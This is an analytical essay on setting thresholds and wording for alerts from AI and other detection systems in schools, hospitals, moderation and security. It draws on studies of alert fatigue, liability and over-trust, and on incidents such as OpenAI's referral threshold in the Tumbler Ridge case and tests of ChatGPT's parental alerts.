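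At a school, the safety assistant down the corridor should hear about any case with more than a 2% chance of being real, and the police dispatcher only about cases above 49.5%. If both get the same alerts, the assistant won't hear about a case with a 20% chance when the threshold is 49.5%, and the dispatcher will get about 200 false alerts a day when it is 2%. The school can send them different alerts, or include the probability in a shared alert and tell each person when to act.

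### Clinicians and moderators

The right threshold can also change from one case to the next. Suppose a doctor gets an alert from the sepsis model whose alerts were right 14.5% of the time, and can either repeat a blood test or start treatment at once. Repeating the test does 1 unit of harm if the patient does not have sepsis and 20 units of good if the patient does. Treatment does 10 units of harm or 40 units of good. On these invented figures, testing is worthwhile when the probability of sepsis is above 5%, and treatment is better than testing above 31%, so the alert supports repeating the test.

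If the patient is getting worse quickly, waiting for the result does more harm. Suppose immediate treatment now gains 100 and the test still gains 20. Treatment is then better than testing when the probability is above 10%, so the same 14.5% alert supports treating straight away. The doctor at the bedside can see how quickly the patient is getting worse, but the model may not have that information. An alert that said "repeat the test" would suit only the first patient.

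Moderators often have three actions of increasing severity. They can label a post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or remove it. The threshold for each step depends on what it adds to the step before:

| Action | Cost if needless | Gain if needed | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Demote | 5 | 15 | 29% |
| Remove | 30 | 40 | 50% |

These figures are also invented, but they show how a platform could change its thresholds without changing its classifier. If a quick appeal process halved the harm of a needless removal, removal would become worthwhile above 29%, and there would be no reason to demote. Insults and threats also need separate thresholds, rather than a single one for "harmful content". If removing a threat of violence gained 200, while labeling or demoting it gained no more than before, the moderator should remove the post at any probability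 above 13% and skip the milder steps.

### Advice, a probability or both

An alert can recommend an action, state a probability, or do both. Advice is quick to read, which matters to an officer with minutes to decide. It also lets an organisation weigh the consequences of acting or not acting before anyone is under time pressure, and apply that judgement consistently. A bare probability leaves the receiver to work out how high it must be to justify acting. Someone who assumes that anything under 50% can wait will ignore an alert giving a 4.5% probability that deserves a check.

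The drawback of advice is that it relies on someone else's judgement of how bad each outcome would be. *Owning Decisions*, a paper on responsibility for decisions made with AI, argues that any recommendation presupposes value judgements, and that descriptive information leaves more of these to the person deciding. It adds that descriptions are not neutral either, since a system's choice of what to describe can favour certain goals.

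People may also follow advice too readily. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between medical help and the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent. Some participants had no AI, while others saw either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). For some of those who saw AI output, the researchers had trained the model to be biased against African-American and Muslim men.

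Participants without AI showed no clear bias. With the biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men among clinicians, and 1.55 times as high among non-experts. With the biased flags, neither group showed a clear difference. But the flags also had less influence when the model was unbiased, so softer wording protects against a biased model partly by reducing the AI's influence whether or not it is biased. An unbiased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that non-experts would do so, while an unbiased flag had no clear effect on them. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased flags, though less than to recommendations.

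The experiment used GPT-2, which is far less capable than current systems, and people have since become much more used to AI advice. It is still a useful test of wording, because participants never interacted with the model and the researchers planted its bias. The flags had no numbers, so the experiment did not test probabilities.

In laboratory studies, volunteers decided whether to pay for salting roads before a possible frost. They made better decisions, though not the best possible ones, when forecasts included numerical uncertainty than when they did not. The benefit did not shrink when the decisions became more complex. These studies offer only indirect support for putting probabilities in urgent alerts, because the volunteers had more time and less at stake than a police officer would.

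Sending both a recommendation and a probability is usually best when there is time to read both. Receivers can follow the recommendation in ordinary cases. The probability helps them decide when to depart from it, because mistakes have different consequences for them or they have knowledge of their own. If there is room for only one, a recommendation suits receivers who have the same options and face the same consequences, while a probability suits the rest, provided they know how high it must be before they should act.

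When the risk is near a threshold, it may be better for the alert to recommend nothing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person for whom a mistake is worse if it went against a recommendation. In this model, adding a neutral "don't know" option can improve decisions, because it indicates an intermediate risk and leaves the person free to use what they know. Withholding a risk score in borderline cases can help for the same reason, since people may read a high score as advice to act. These results are mathematical and depend on the model's assumptions.

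### A simulation of security alerts

Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing the analysts who sort computer security alerts a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation to escalate the alert or close it. They assume that missing an attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm. By the cost-loss rule, the analyst should then escalate any alert whose probability of being an attack is above 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%.

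They compared three decision rules on a public set of network records, using two classifiers. The first escalated alerts with a raw score of at least 50%. The second required 70%, to imitate cautious analysts who see uncalibrated confidence scores and act only on high ones. The third used calibrated probabilities and the 9.1% threshold.

| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
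|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The lower threshold cut the total cost by 83% with one classifier and 93% with the other. It remained the best of the three when the cost of a miss ranged from five to twenty times that of a false alarm. But it produced about 57% more false alarms than the 50% rule with logistic regression, and about 50% more with the random forest.

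The simulation shows how much harm a badly chosen threshold can do, but it is not evidence that the display works, because it used fixed rules in place of real analysts. The simulated analysts with the new display followed its recommendation every time. Real analysts might tire of the extra false alarms and start closing alerts unread, which would raise the number of misses again. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 participants but have not run it.

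The proposal's safety rule escalates any alert with high uncertainty, even one below the 9.1% threshold. But the high-uncertainty label covers probabilities from 45% to 55%, all far above that threshold, so the rule never changes a decision. The main comparison also lacks a rule that escalates everything. At these costs, escalating everything beats escalating nothing whenever more than one record in eleven is an attack, so it is the obvious baseline for data with many attacks.

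### Who sets the costs

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many needless responses to accept for each one that is needed. In the running example, the number is 50 for a quiet check and about one for an armed response in place of a check. A school board can answer this question more easily than it can put a number on the harm of frightening a child. If the board would accept nine needless lockdowns for each one that was needed, the threshold for a lockdown is one in ten. Richardson describes another method, which offers people a hypothetical choice between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best and worst ones. He also notes that people who dislike risk will want to act at lower probabilities than a calculation based on average outcomes would suggest.

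A vendor can measure how often its software is wrong, but it has no special authority on how bad each mistake is. Even so, whoever sends an alert often sets the threshold for sending it. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI's automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but the reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before telling the police.

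OpenAI had set that threshold itself, although the threshold determined what Canadian police would hear about. By the time of the letter, the company had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and relaxed its criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria, and promised to work on the criteria with the Canadian government. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still describes the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

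One terrible miss is a reason to re-examine a threshold, but it does not show where the threshold should be. Lowering the threshold also means reporting more harmless people to the police, and O'Leary gave no estimate of how many. The number could be large even if the reviewers are good, because there are hundreds of millions of users and very few attackers.

The people harmed by a false alert are rarely the ones who choose the threshold. *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems in policing mental health*, a review, cites a study in which people with a mental health flag were more likely to face charges and spent longer in custody than people without one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the flag may not have caused the difference. But a designer who considers only the officers' time when weighing false alerts would overlook such harms.

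The decision belongs with a body that answers for both kinds of mistake, such as a school board working with the police, or a hospital committee that includes patients. It should record how seriously it weighed each kind of mistake, so that others can challenge its judgment, and say who may depart from it. A doctor needs that freedom for individual patients, but a contractor who reviews camera images probably does not.

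### Blame for ignoring an alert

A person who ignores a correct alert may face a lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people acting as jurors read about radiologists sued for missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

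Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologists. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling participants the AI's false omission rate (the share of its all-clear results that are wrong) reduced the proportion siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein also reports that people who knew the AI made mistakes were more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it.

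A second experiment by the same group varied how many times the radiologist looked at the brain scan. In every version, the AI flagged the scan correctly and the radiologist disagreed, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains. Participants read that the radiologist had looked either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, and 74 of 140 when the radiologist had looked twice. The second look made no difference to the patient, but it may have made the radiologist seem more careful.

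These experiments used written cases, whereas a real jury would hear witnesses and deliberate. Every case also involved a missed diagnosis and a badly harmed patient, so the experiments cannot show how jurors would treat a doctor who obeyed a false alert. An earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults suggests that jurors might be lenient. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports the study's conclusion that doctors who accept an AI's advice to give nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

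If people expect more blame for ignoring an alert than for obeying one, their thresholds for obeying it will fall. Suppose a principal must choose between a quiet check and calling armed police, and the alert recommends the police. If the principal expects blame worth 200 units for wrongly ignoring that advice, the threshold for calling the police falls from 49.5% to 49 ÷ (49 + 50 + 200), or 16%. The principal would then call armed police to the school on an 18% alert, when a check would have been better. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a system should generally give a recommendation less often when the receiver faces a greater penalty for going against it. In hospitals, Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both juror studies, expects patients to suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests as a result of such blame.

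Senders face similar pressure. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the shooting. A company that fears being sued for staying silent has a reason to send more alerts, and a receiver who fears being sued for ignoring alerts has a reason to act on more of them, even though other people bear part of the burden of a needless response.

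An organisation can reduce this distortion by writing down which action each kind of alert supports and defending staff who follow that policy. A principal who checks the camera after an alert with a 4.5% chance of being real is then following the school board's policy, even if the threat turns out to be real. Including the probability in the alert also records what the receiver knew at the time. That record could protect someone who held back after a 4.5% alert, but it could count against someone who ignored one marked 68%.

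## Limit how many alerts each person receives

In the running example, checking the live camera after every alert means 209 checks a day. At two minutes each, they would take one person about seven hours. Each check may be worthwhile on its own, but someone who has to make all 209 will probably start to hurry or skip some, and may skip the check on a real alert.

### Two explanations of alert fatigue

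People may stop responding to alerts because they have too many alerts, and too much other work, to deal with each one properly. They will then neglect even alerts that are usually right. Others may have learned that most alerts are wrong and reasonably decided to spend their time on something else. Researchers call the drop in response after many false alarms the cry-wolf effect. An overloaded nurse needs fewer alerts or less other work. If nurses ignore alerts because most are wrong, they need more accurate alerts or a faster way to check them.

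Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for signs of overload and desensitisation in the records of 112 primary care clinicians, who received drug alerts and reminders about care. Desensitisation means that people respond less to the same alert the longer they are exposed to it. Each additional reminder during a visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats made them 10% less likely. The amount of work made no clear difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

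Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a form of overload because picking out the informative alerts among them takes effort. But a doctor who has already considered a reminder for the same patient learns little from seeing it again, so dismissing it can also be sensible. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right, and patients who trigger many reminders may differ from others in ways that affect how doctors respond. Removing repeats makes sense under either explanation. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year, and a hospital could remove many of these without losing much information.

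Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for some other purpose. Some felt less fatigue from poor alerts than from useful ones, because they had stopped relying on the poor ones. A hospital that only asks staff how tired they are of alerts could therefore find little fatigue even when staff are ignoring the alerts.

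### The Berlin experiments

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with a total of 256 participants at the Technical University of Berlin. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product and signalled a probable fault with a red light. In every group, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how common faulty containers were across five groups, so that roughly 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were right. They told participants the system's true record after a practice session.

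In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored the rest, and three responded to nearly all. Of the 21 people whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 responded to almost every one.

The group with the most reliable alarms ignored the fewest, even though it got the most. At the published rates, it got about 72 alarms per 100 containers, while the group with the least reliable alarms got about 42. People were therefore responding to how often the alarms were right, not to how many they got.

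Ignoring the unreliable alarms was also the best strategy under the experiment's rules. Participants gained two points for a right decision and lost two for either kind of mistake, so responding made sense only if an alarm was more than 50% likely to be right. If 30% of alarms are right, someone who ignores them all makes the right decision 70% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 30% of them is right only 58% of the time. In a real plant, where a missed fault might do far more harm than a needless repair, ignoring the same alarms could be a serious mistake.

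*Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) appears to analyse the same experiment, as its 56 participants have the same average age and the same numbers of men and women. People who thought the alarms were more reliable responded to them more often, with a correlation of 0.65. Their stated trust did not explain this link. Trust was lowest where half the alarms were right, even though people responded less often where only 10% were. Asking staff whether they trust an alert is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will act on it.

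In the second experiment, another 80 people could check an alarm before deciding. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their other task, and it always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even in the group where 90% of alarms were false, people checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. They made the right decision after 98% of alarms. But checking left people with less of their other task done. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, participants completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

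Making each check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task, in the fourth experiment, reduced it more. People whose alarms were right 10% of the time then ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were right, checking was still the most common response. These results support both explanations of fatigue. People ignored alarms because the alarms were usually wrong, but they did so much less when they could check them and weren't too busy to do it.

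The participants were mostly students working in sessions of about 13 minutes, so the experiments cannot show what happens after months of false alarms. Real checks are also less conclusive. A guard who looks at a camera feed may see only a student's back. But the results favour giving people a quick way to check alerts and enough time to do so. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear orders to respond to every alarm when checking is impossible and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots have such orders for collision warnings. The researchers mention alarms with several levels of likelihood as an alternative.

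### Do false alarms also make people doubt silence?

False alarms clearly reduce compliance. Their effect on reliance, the habit of taking no precautions when there is no alert, is less certain. Manzey and colleagues found no sign of an effect. In their first experiment, everyone in the three groups with the least reliable alarms left unflagged containers alone. But between 86% and 98% of the unflagged containers in those groups were fine, so people had good reason to leave them alone, and the experiment could have missed a modest effect of false alarms.

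Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had found that false alarms could damage reliance too. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether this depends on how much people think is at stake. Seventy-two students looked for the digit 3 in blurry pictures, helped by a system that indicated whether it was there. They could take a second look for a small penalty. Half believed the task represented cancer screening, and half believed it represented sorting two kinds of tissue.

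In one version of the system, only 60% of alarms were right. Of the three versions, this one led people to take the most second looks in the cancer group, after both alarms and silence, but the fewest in the tissue group. This is weak evidence, since each combination of system and story had only about 12 people, and the statistical tests did not confirm that the three versions affected alarms and silence differently. When alarms and silence were both right 80% of the time, participants rechecked silence more often. They seem to have wanted stronger evidence before doing nothing than before responding.

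If the same happens in a hospital, a nurse who has seen many false sepsis alerts may also start reading the charts of patients the system marked low-risk. This could catch some sepsis cases the system missed, but it would use up the time the system was supposed to save.

### Drug, vital-sign and sepsis alerts

Doctors reject most drug alerts at many hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found override rates from 49% to 96%. These alerts mostly came from fixed rules about doses, allergies and drug combinations, rather than from AI. An override can be the right decision, and *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014) classified about half of the overrides it examined as appropriate. Yet a high override rate is often taken as a measure of alert fatigue, and a review,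 *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), includes it in the definition. To measure alert fatigue, a hospital needs to count the correct alerts its doctors rejected.

According to the same review, three remedies for drug alerts have worked at single hospitals: ranking alerts by severity, making doctors give a reason for overriding the most serious ones, and using machine learning to hide alerts that a particular doctor tends to reject. The last is risky because if a tired doctor has been rejecting good alerts, the software will learn to hide them.

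Wearable monitors that continuously measure patients' vital signs are another source of alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of these alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some hospitals they switched alarms off because of earlier alarm fatigue. These counts show that the problem is common, but they don't measure how large the effects were.

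*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff therefore had many alerts to read and little reason to be reassured when a patient had no alert.

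Newer models catch more cases, but most of their alerts are still false. When the updated product that Wong and colleagues tested was set to catch 60% of cases, no more than about a quarter of its alerts were correct at any site. The comparison with the Michigan site is rough because the sites differ, but it suggests that newer models have reduced missed cases more than false alerts.

Alerts can be useful even when staff get a lot of them. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), Arabi and colleagues introduced sepsis alerts on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia at different times, in random order. The alerts came from a simple score rather than AI, and about one patient in six triggered one. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alerts. The trial tested a whole programme of screening and response, so other sepsis alerts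 would not necessarily save lives. But the result shows that a hospital should not judge an alert by the number of false alarms alone.

### Tornado warnings and air traffic control

Outside hospitals, researchers disagree about whether the cry-wolf effect does much harm. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for other influences on the number of deaths. Tornadoes in areas where the rate was one standard deviation higher killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

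Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether the person took shelter or other protective action. Respondents overestimated how accurate warnings were, and their estimates were unrelated to their county's actual false-alarm rate.

Neither method is conclusive. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not adjust for, and people may tell a survey that they took shelter when they did not. But if residents don't know their local false-alarm rate, they are unlikely to be responding to it. They also have a good reason to take shelter even when most warnings are false, since it takes only a few minutes and could save their lives. The students in Berlin did not have this reason, because they lost two points for either mistake.

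Air traffic controllers provide clearer evidence against a general cry-wolf effect. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

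The controllers' situation resembles the second Berlin experiment. They can see the aircraft on a screen and quickly check whether an alert is right. They also got far better alerts than most receivers do. The finding is little reassurance for someone who gets 20 false alerts for every true one and has no independent view of the case.

### A school that switched off its detector

An organisation can also stop using alerts. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off Wi-AI, a system that uses Wi-Fi signals to find concealed weapons and can alert staff. It kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reported that Hempfield was one of 15 school districts expected to try the system.

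The hope was that Wi-AI would be 95% accurate, which might have made it the school's main security system. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, replied that the school was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed conditions in the building for the unreliable results. The district will get its money back and keep its walk-through detectors.

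Even 95% might not have been enough. If that meant wrongly flagging 5% of harmless students, a school of 1,000 would get about 50 false alerts every morning. Switching the system off was probably better than leaving it on for staff to ignore, because an ignored detector can still give parents and teachers a false sense of security. The school kept its older detectors, so switching off the new system did not end screening. The case is evidence of poor accuracy, but not of alert fatigue, because TechSpot did not report how staff responded to the alerts.

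### What each remedy costs in misses

The simplest way to send fewer alerts is to raise the threshold. How many more real cases this misses depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that in the running example the scores of real and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width. A sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% then put the centres 3.7 standard deviations apart (1.64 + 2.05). A threshold that only 0.4% of harmless cases exceed lies 2.65 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve and 1.05 below the centre of the real one, so 85% of real cases still trigger an alert, down from 95%.

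The table compares this with other remedies. The grouping row assumes that each false alarm produces four alerts about the same object, which the system combines into one.

| Remedy | Alerts a day | Share right | Real cases missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| Higher threshold | 48.5 | 18% | 1.5 |
| Reviewer with similar errors to the system's | 48.5 | 18% | 1.5 |
| Much higher threshold | 12.5 | 54% | 3.3 |
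| Independent reviewer | 12.5 | 68% | 1.5 |
| Grouping repeated alerts | 59.5 | 16% | 0.5 |

A reviewer who is fooled by the same images as the system does no better than a higher threshold, which costs nothing and causes no delay. An independent reviewer is much more useful, because the school would miss more than twice as many real cases if it raised the threshold to get the same number of alerts. Before paying for a second check, an organisation should find out whether the reviewer can see something the system cannot, such as a live view from another camera.

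A higher threshold removes some true alerts, but it can still help staff find more real cases if they ignore fewer of the alerts that remain. With no remedy, the system sends 209 alerts a day, of which 9.5 are true. With the threshold at 0.4%, it sends 48.5, of which 8.5 are true. The higher threshold therefore reaches more real cases if staff would act on all 48.5 alerts but on fewer than about 90% of the 209. If they already check almost every alert, as the controllers seem to, raising the threshold only adds misses. An organisation can tell which situation it is in by checking how often staff acted on alerts that proved correct.

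Grouping is the cheapest remedy in the table, but it can make staff miss a true alert. Staff who have dismissed an alert about an umbrella stand may not look again when someone with a gun walks past it and the system adds the new alert to the old group. If this happened with one true alert in ten, misses would rise to about 1.5 a day, the same as with a reviewer. A new person, a new place or a much higher score should therefore start a new alert.

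Each alert can also go to fewer people. If a school sends all 209 alerts to each of four staff members, it sends 836 messages, and each person may assume that someone else is responding. If each alert goes to one named person instead, each of the four receives about 52. But if that person is away or busy for one alert in ten and nobody takes over, the school misses about one more real case a day, so an unanswered alert should pass to a second person after a set time. Duke similarly routed sepsis alerts to rapid response nurses.

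Some alerts can be removed without causing more misses because the receiver can't act on them, such as tips about possible child abuse that contain too little information to investigate.

### Parental alerts that rarely came

A parent whose child uses ChatGPT has the opposite problem from a nurse on a busy ward. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in danger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, trained staff review what the system detects and contact the parents if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false but said it preferred this to staying silent.

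In October 2026, testers reported that the system rarely alerted parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a test in which researchers posed as teenagers and wrote about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. The parents' accounts received two alerts, and the system did not repeat either one when the sensitive conversations continued.

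The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, ran the test. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts, although testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Some of these conversations lasted up to an hour. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, from the same organisation, Fowler (2026) counts four alerts across its wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

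OpenAI disputed the findings. A representative told Tech Times UK that linking two accounts can take several hours because the company has to check that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Once that is done, OpenAI has committed to alerting parents within an hour. It also argued that much of the testing happened before its family controls had fully launched. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without producing an alert.

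Dividing two alerts by 450 prompts does not give the share of emergencies the system catches, because many prompts belonged to the same conversation and a parent needs only one alert about a crisis. A prompt can also deserve a hotline number without showing the acute distress that OpenAI requires before it contacts a parent. The long conversations on new accounts are stronger evidence of misses, at least where the accounts had been linked for several hours, but they cannot show whether the software failed to flag them or the reviewers decided against an alert. Because every tester was pretending to be in trouble, the test also cannot measure how many false alerts a more sensitive system would send to other families.

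A parent who expects an alert within an hour may take an evening without alerts as a sign that their teenager is safe, even if the accounts are not yet fully linked. OpenAI could reduce this risk by telling parents when alerts become active and warning them that a teenager may be in danger even if no alert comes.

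## Keep people from trusting an alert too much

Over-trust, the opposite of alert fatigue, starts when an alert leads people to expect what it describes. Once an alert has mentioned a gun, a dark object in someone's hand looks more like one. The alert also draws attention to what it mentions and away from everything else. Receivers can also stop looking for evidence themselves, because the alert seems to settle the question. Time pressure probably makes all of this worse, though the evidence on that is mixed.

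### Officers told to expect a gun

The experiment closest to a false gun alert did not involve AI. For *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), the criminologist Paul Taylor put 306 serving police officers, one at a time, in a firearms simulator with a laser pistol. Every officer heard a dispatcher report a possible trespasser, a man peering into the windows of a house. A control group of 100 heard nothing more. Half of the remaining officers heard an update that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the other half heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone.

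Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* reports that the officers then saw a man facing them with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds, he quickly pulled out one hand and pointed a phone at about half the officers and a handgun at the rest.

| What the dispatcher added | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% |
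| Nothing | 28% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |

Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so these rates are rough. The Wilson interval runs from 48% to 74% for officers who expected a gun and from 17% to 42% for the control group. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

When the man drew a handgun, every officer fired, whatever the dispatcher had said. The gun warning therefore prevented no mistakes in this experiment. It may have saved time, because Taylor noticed that officers who expected a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun. A correct warning could also protect officers in ways the simulator did not test, such as by prompting them to take cover before they approach.

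Most of the officers who heard the gun update shot a man holding a phone, even though the dispatcher had hedged with the word "appears". Taylor did not test an unhedged version, so the hedge may have helped a little, but it was clearly not enough. According to *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), he thinks officers unconsciously looked for signs that fitted what they had heard, and he recommends tactics that give them more time. Officers who respond to an AI gun alert, as at Kenwood High School, also arrive expecting a gun.

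### Where people look, and how hard

People also form expectations when there is no alert. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten people who read mammograms for England's breast screening programme, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience. All ten read the cases on their own and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas.

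AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results, published in July 2026. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about ten) when working alone, but only 39% (five or six) with the tool. Readers also looked at them slightly less closely with the tool, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

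For the same readers, the tool's misses did more damage than its false alarms. When the tool wrongly marked something on a healthy mammogram, they cleared the patient 39% of the time, compared with 21% when they read the same images without the tool. In one such case, the tool scored three areas at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six readers had marked something suspicious there without the tool, but only two did so with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Reading the images a second time may also have helped.

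Directing attention is also how an alert helps. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at the areas it had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that they also detected cancer more accurately. The danger is that people may miss an event in a place the system did not flag. For example, a guard who gets an alert about a bag by the east door may stop watching the west door.

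People also check less when disagreeing takes work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants reviewed an AI's readings of tables of emissions data. Those who had to supply a correction for every reading they marked as wrong let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, apparently the same one, and adds that people with more favourable attitudes to AI were also less likely to correct it. If accepting an alert takes one tap but rejecting it requires a form, staff will probably accept some alerts they doubt.

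### Deciding against the clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. For half the images, they had only ten seconds.

With no time limit, the experts gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.57 and the AI's a weight of 0.41. With a ten-second limit, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. In about 7% of the assessments, an expert working alone judged correctly whether the figure was above 25%, a cut-off that matters for genetic testing, but got it wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This was no more common with the time limit (19 times in 280) than without it (19 times), but the average error in these cases was larger with the limit, at 28 percentage points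 compared with 19.

Nineteen cases are too few to be conclusive. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some experts may have changed their minds for other reasons. Rosbach and colleagues also note that people relied more on automation under time pressure in some earlier studies and less in others. Even with the time limit, the AI reduced the typical error from about 15 points to 12. People in a hurry may rely on an alert because they have little other information, which is sensible if the alert is good.

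### Doctors who received wrong advice

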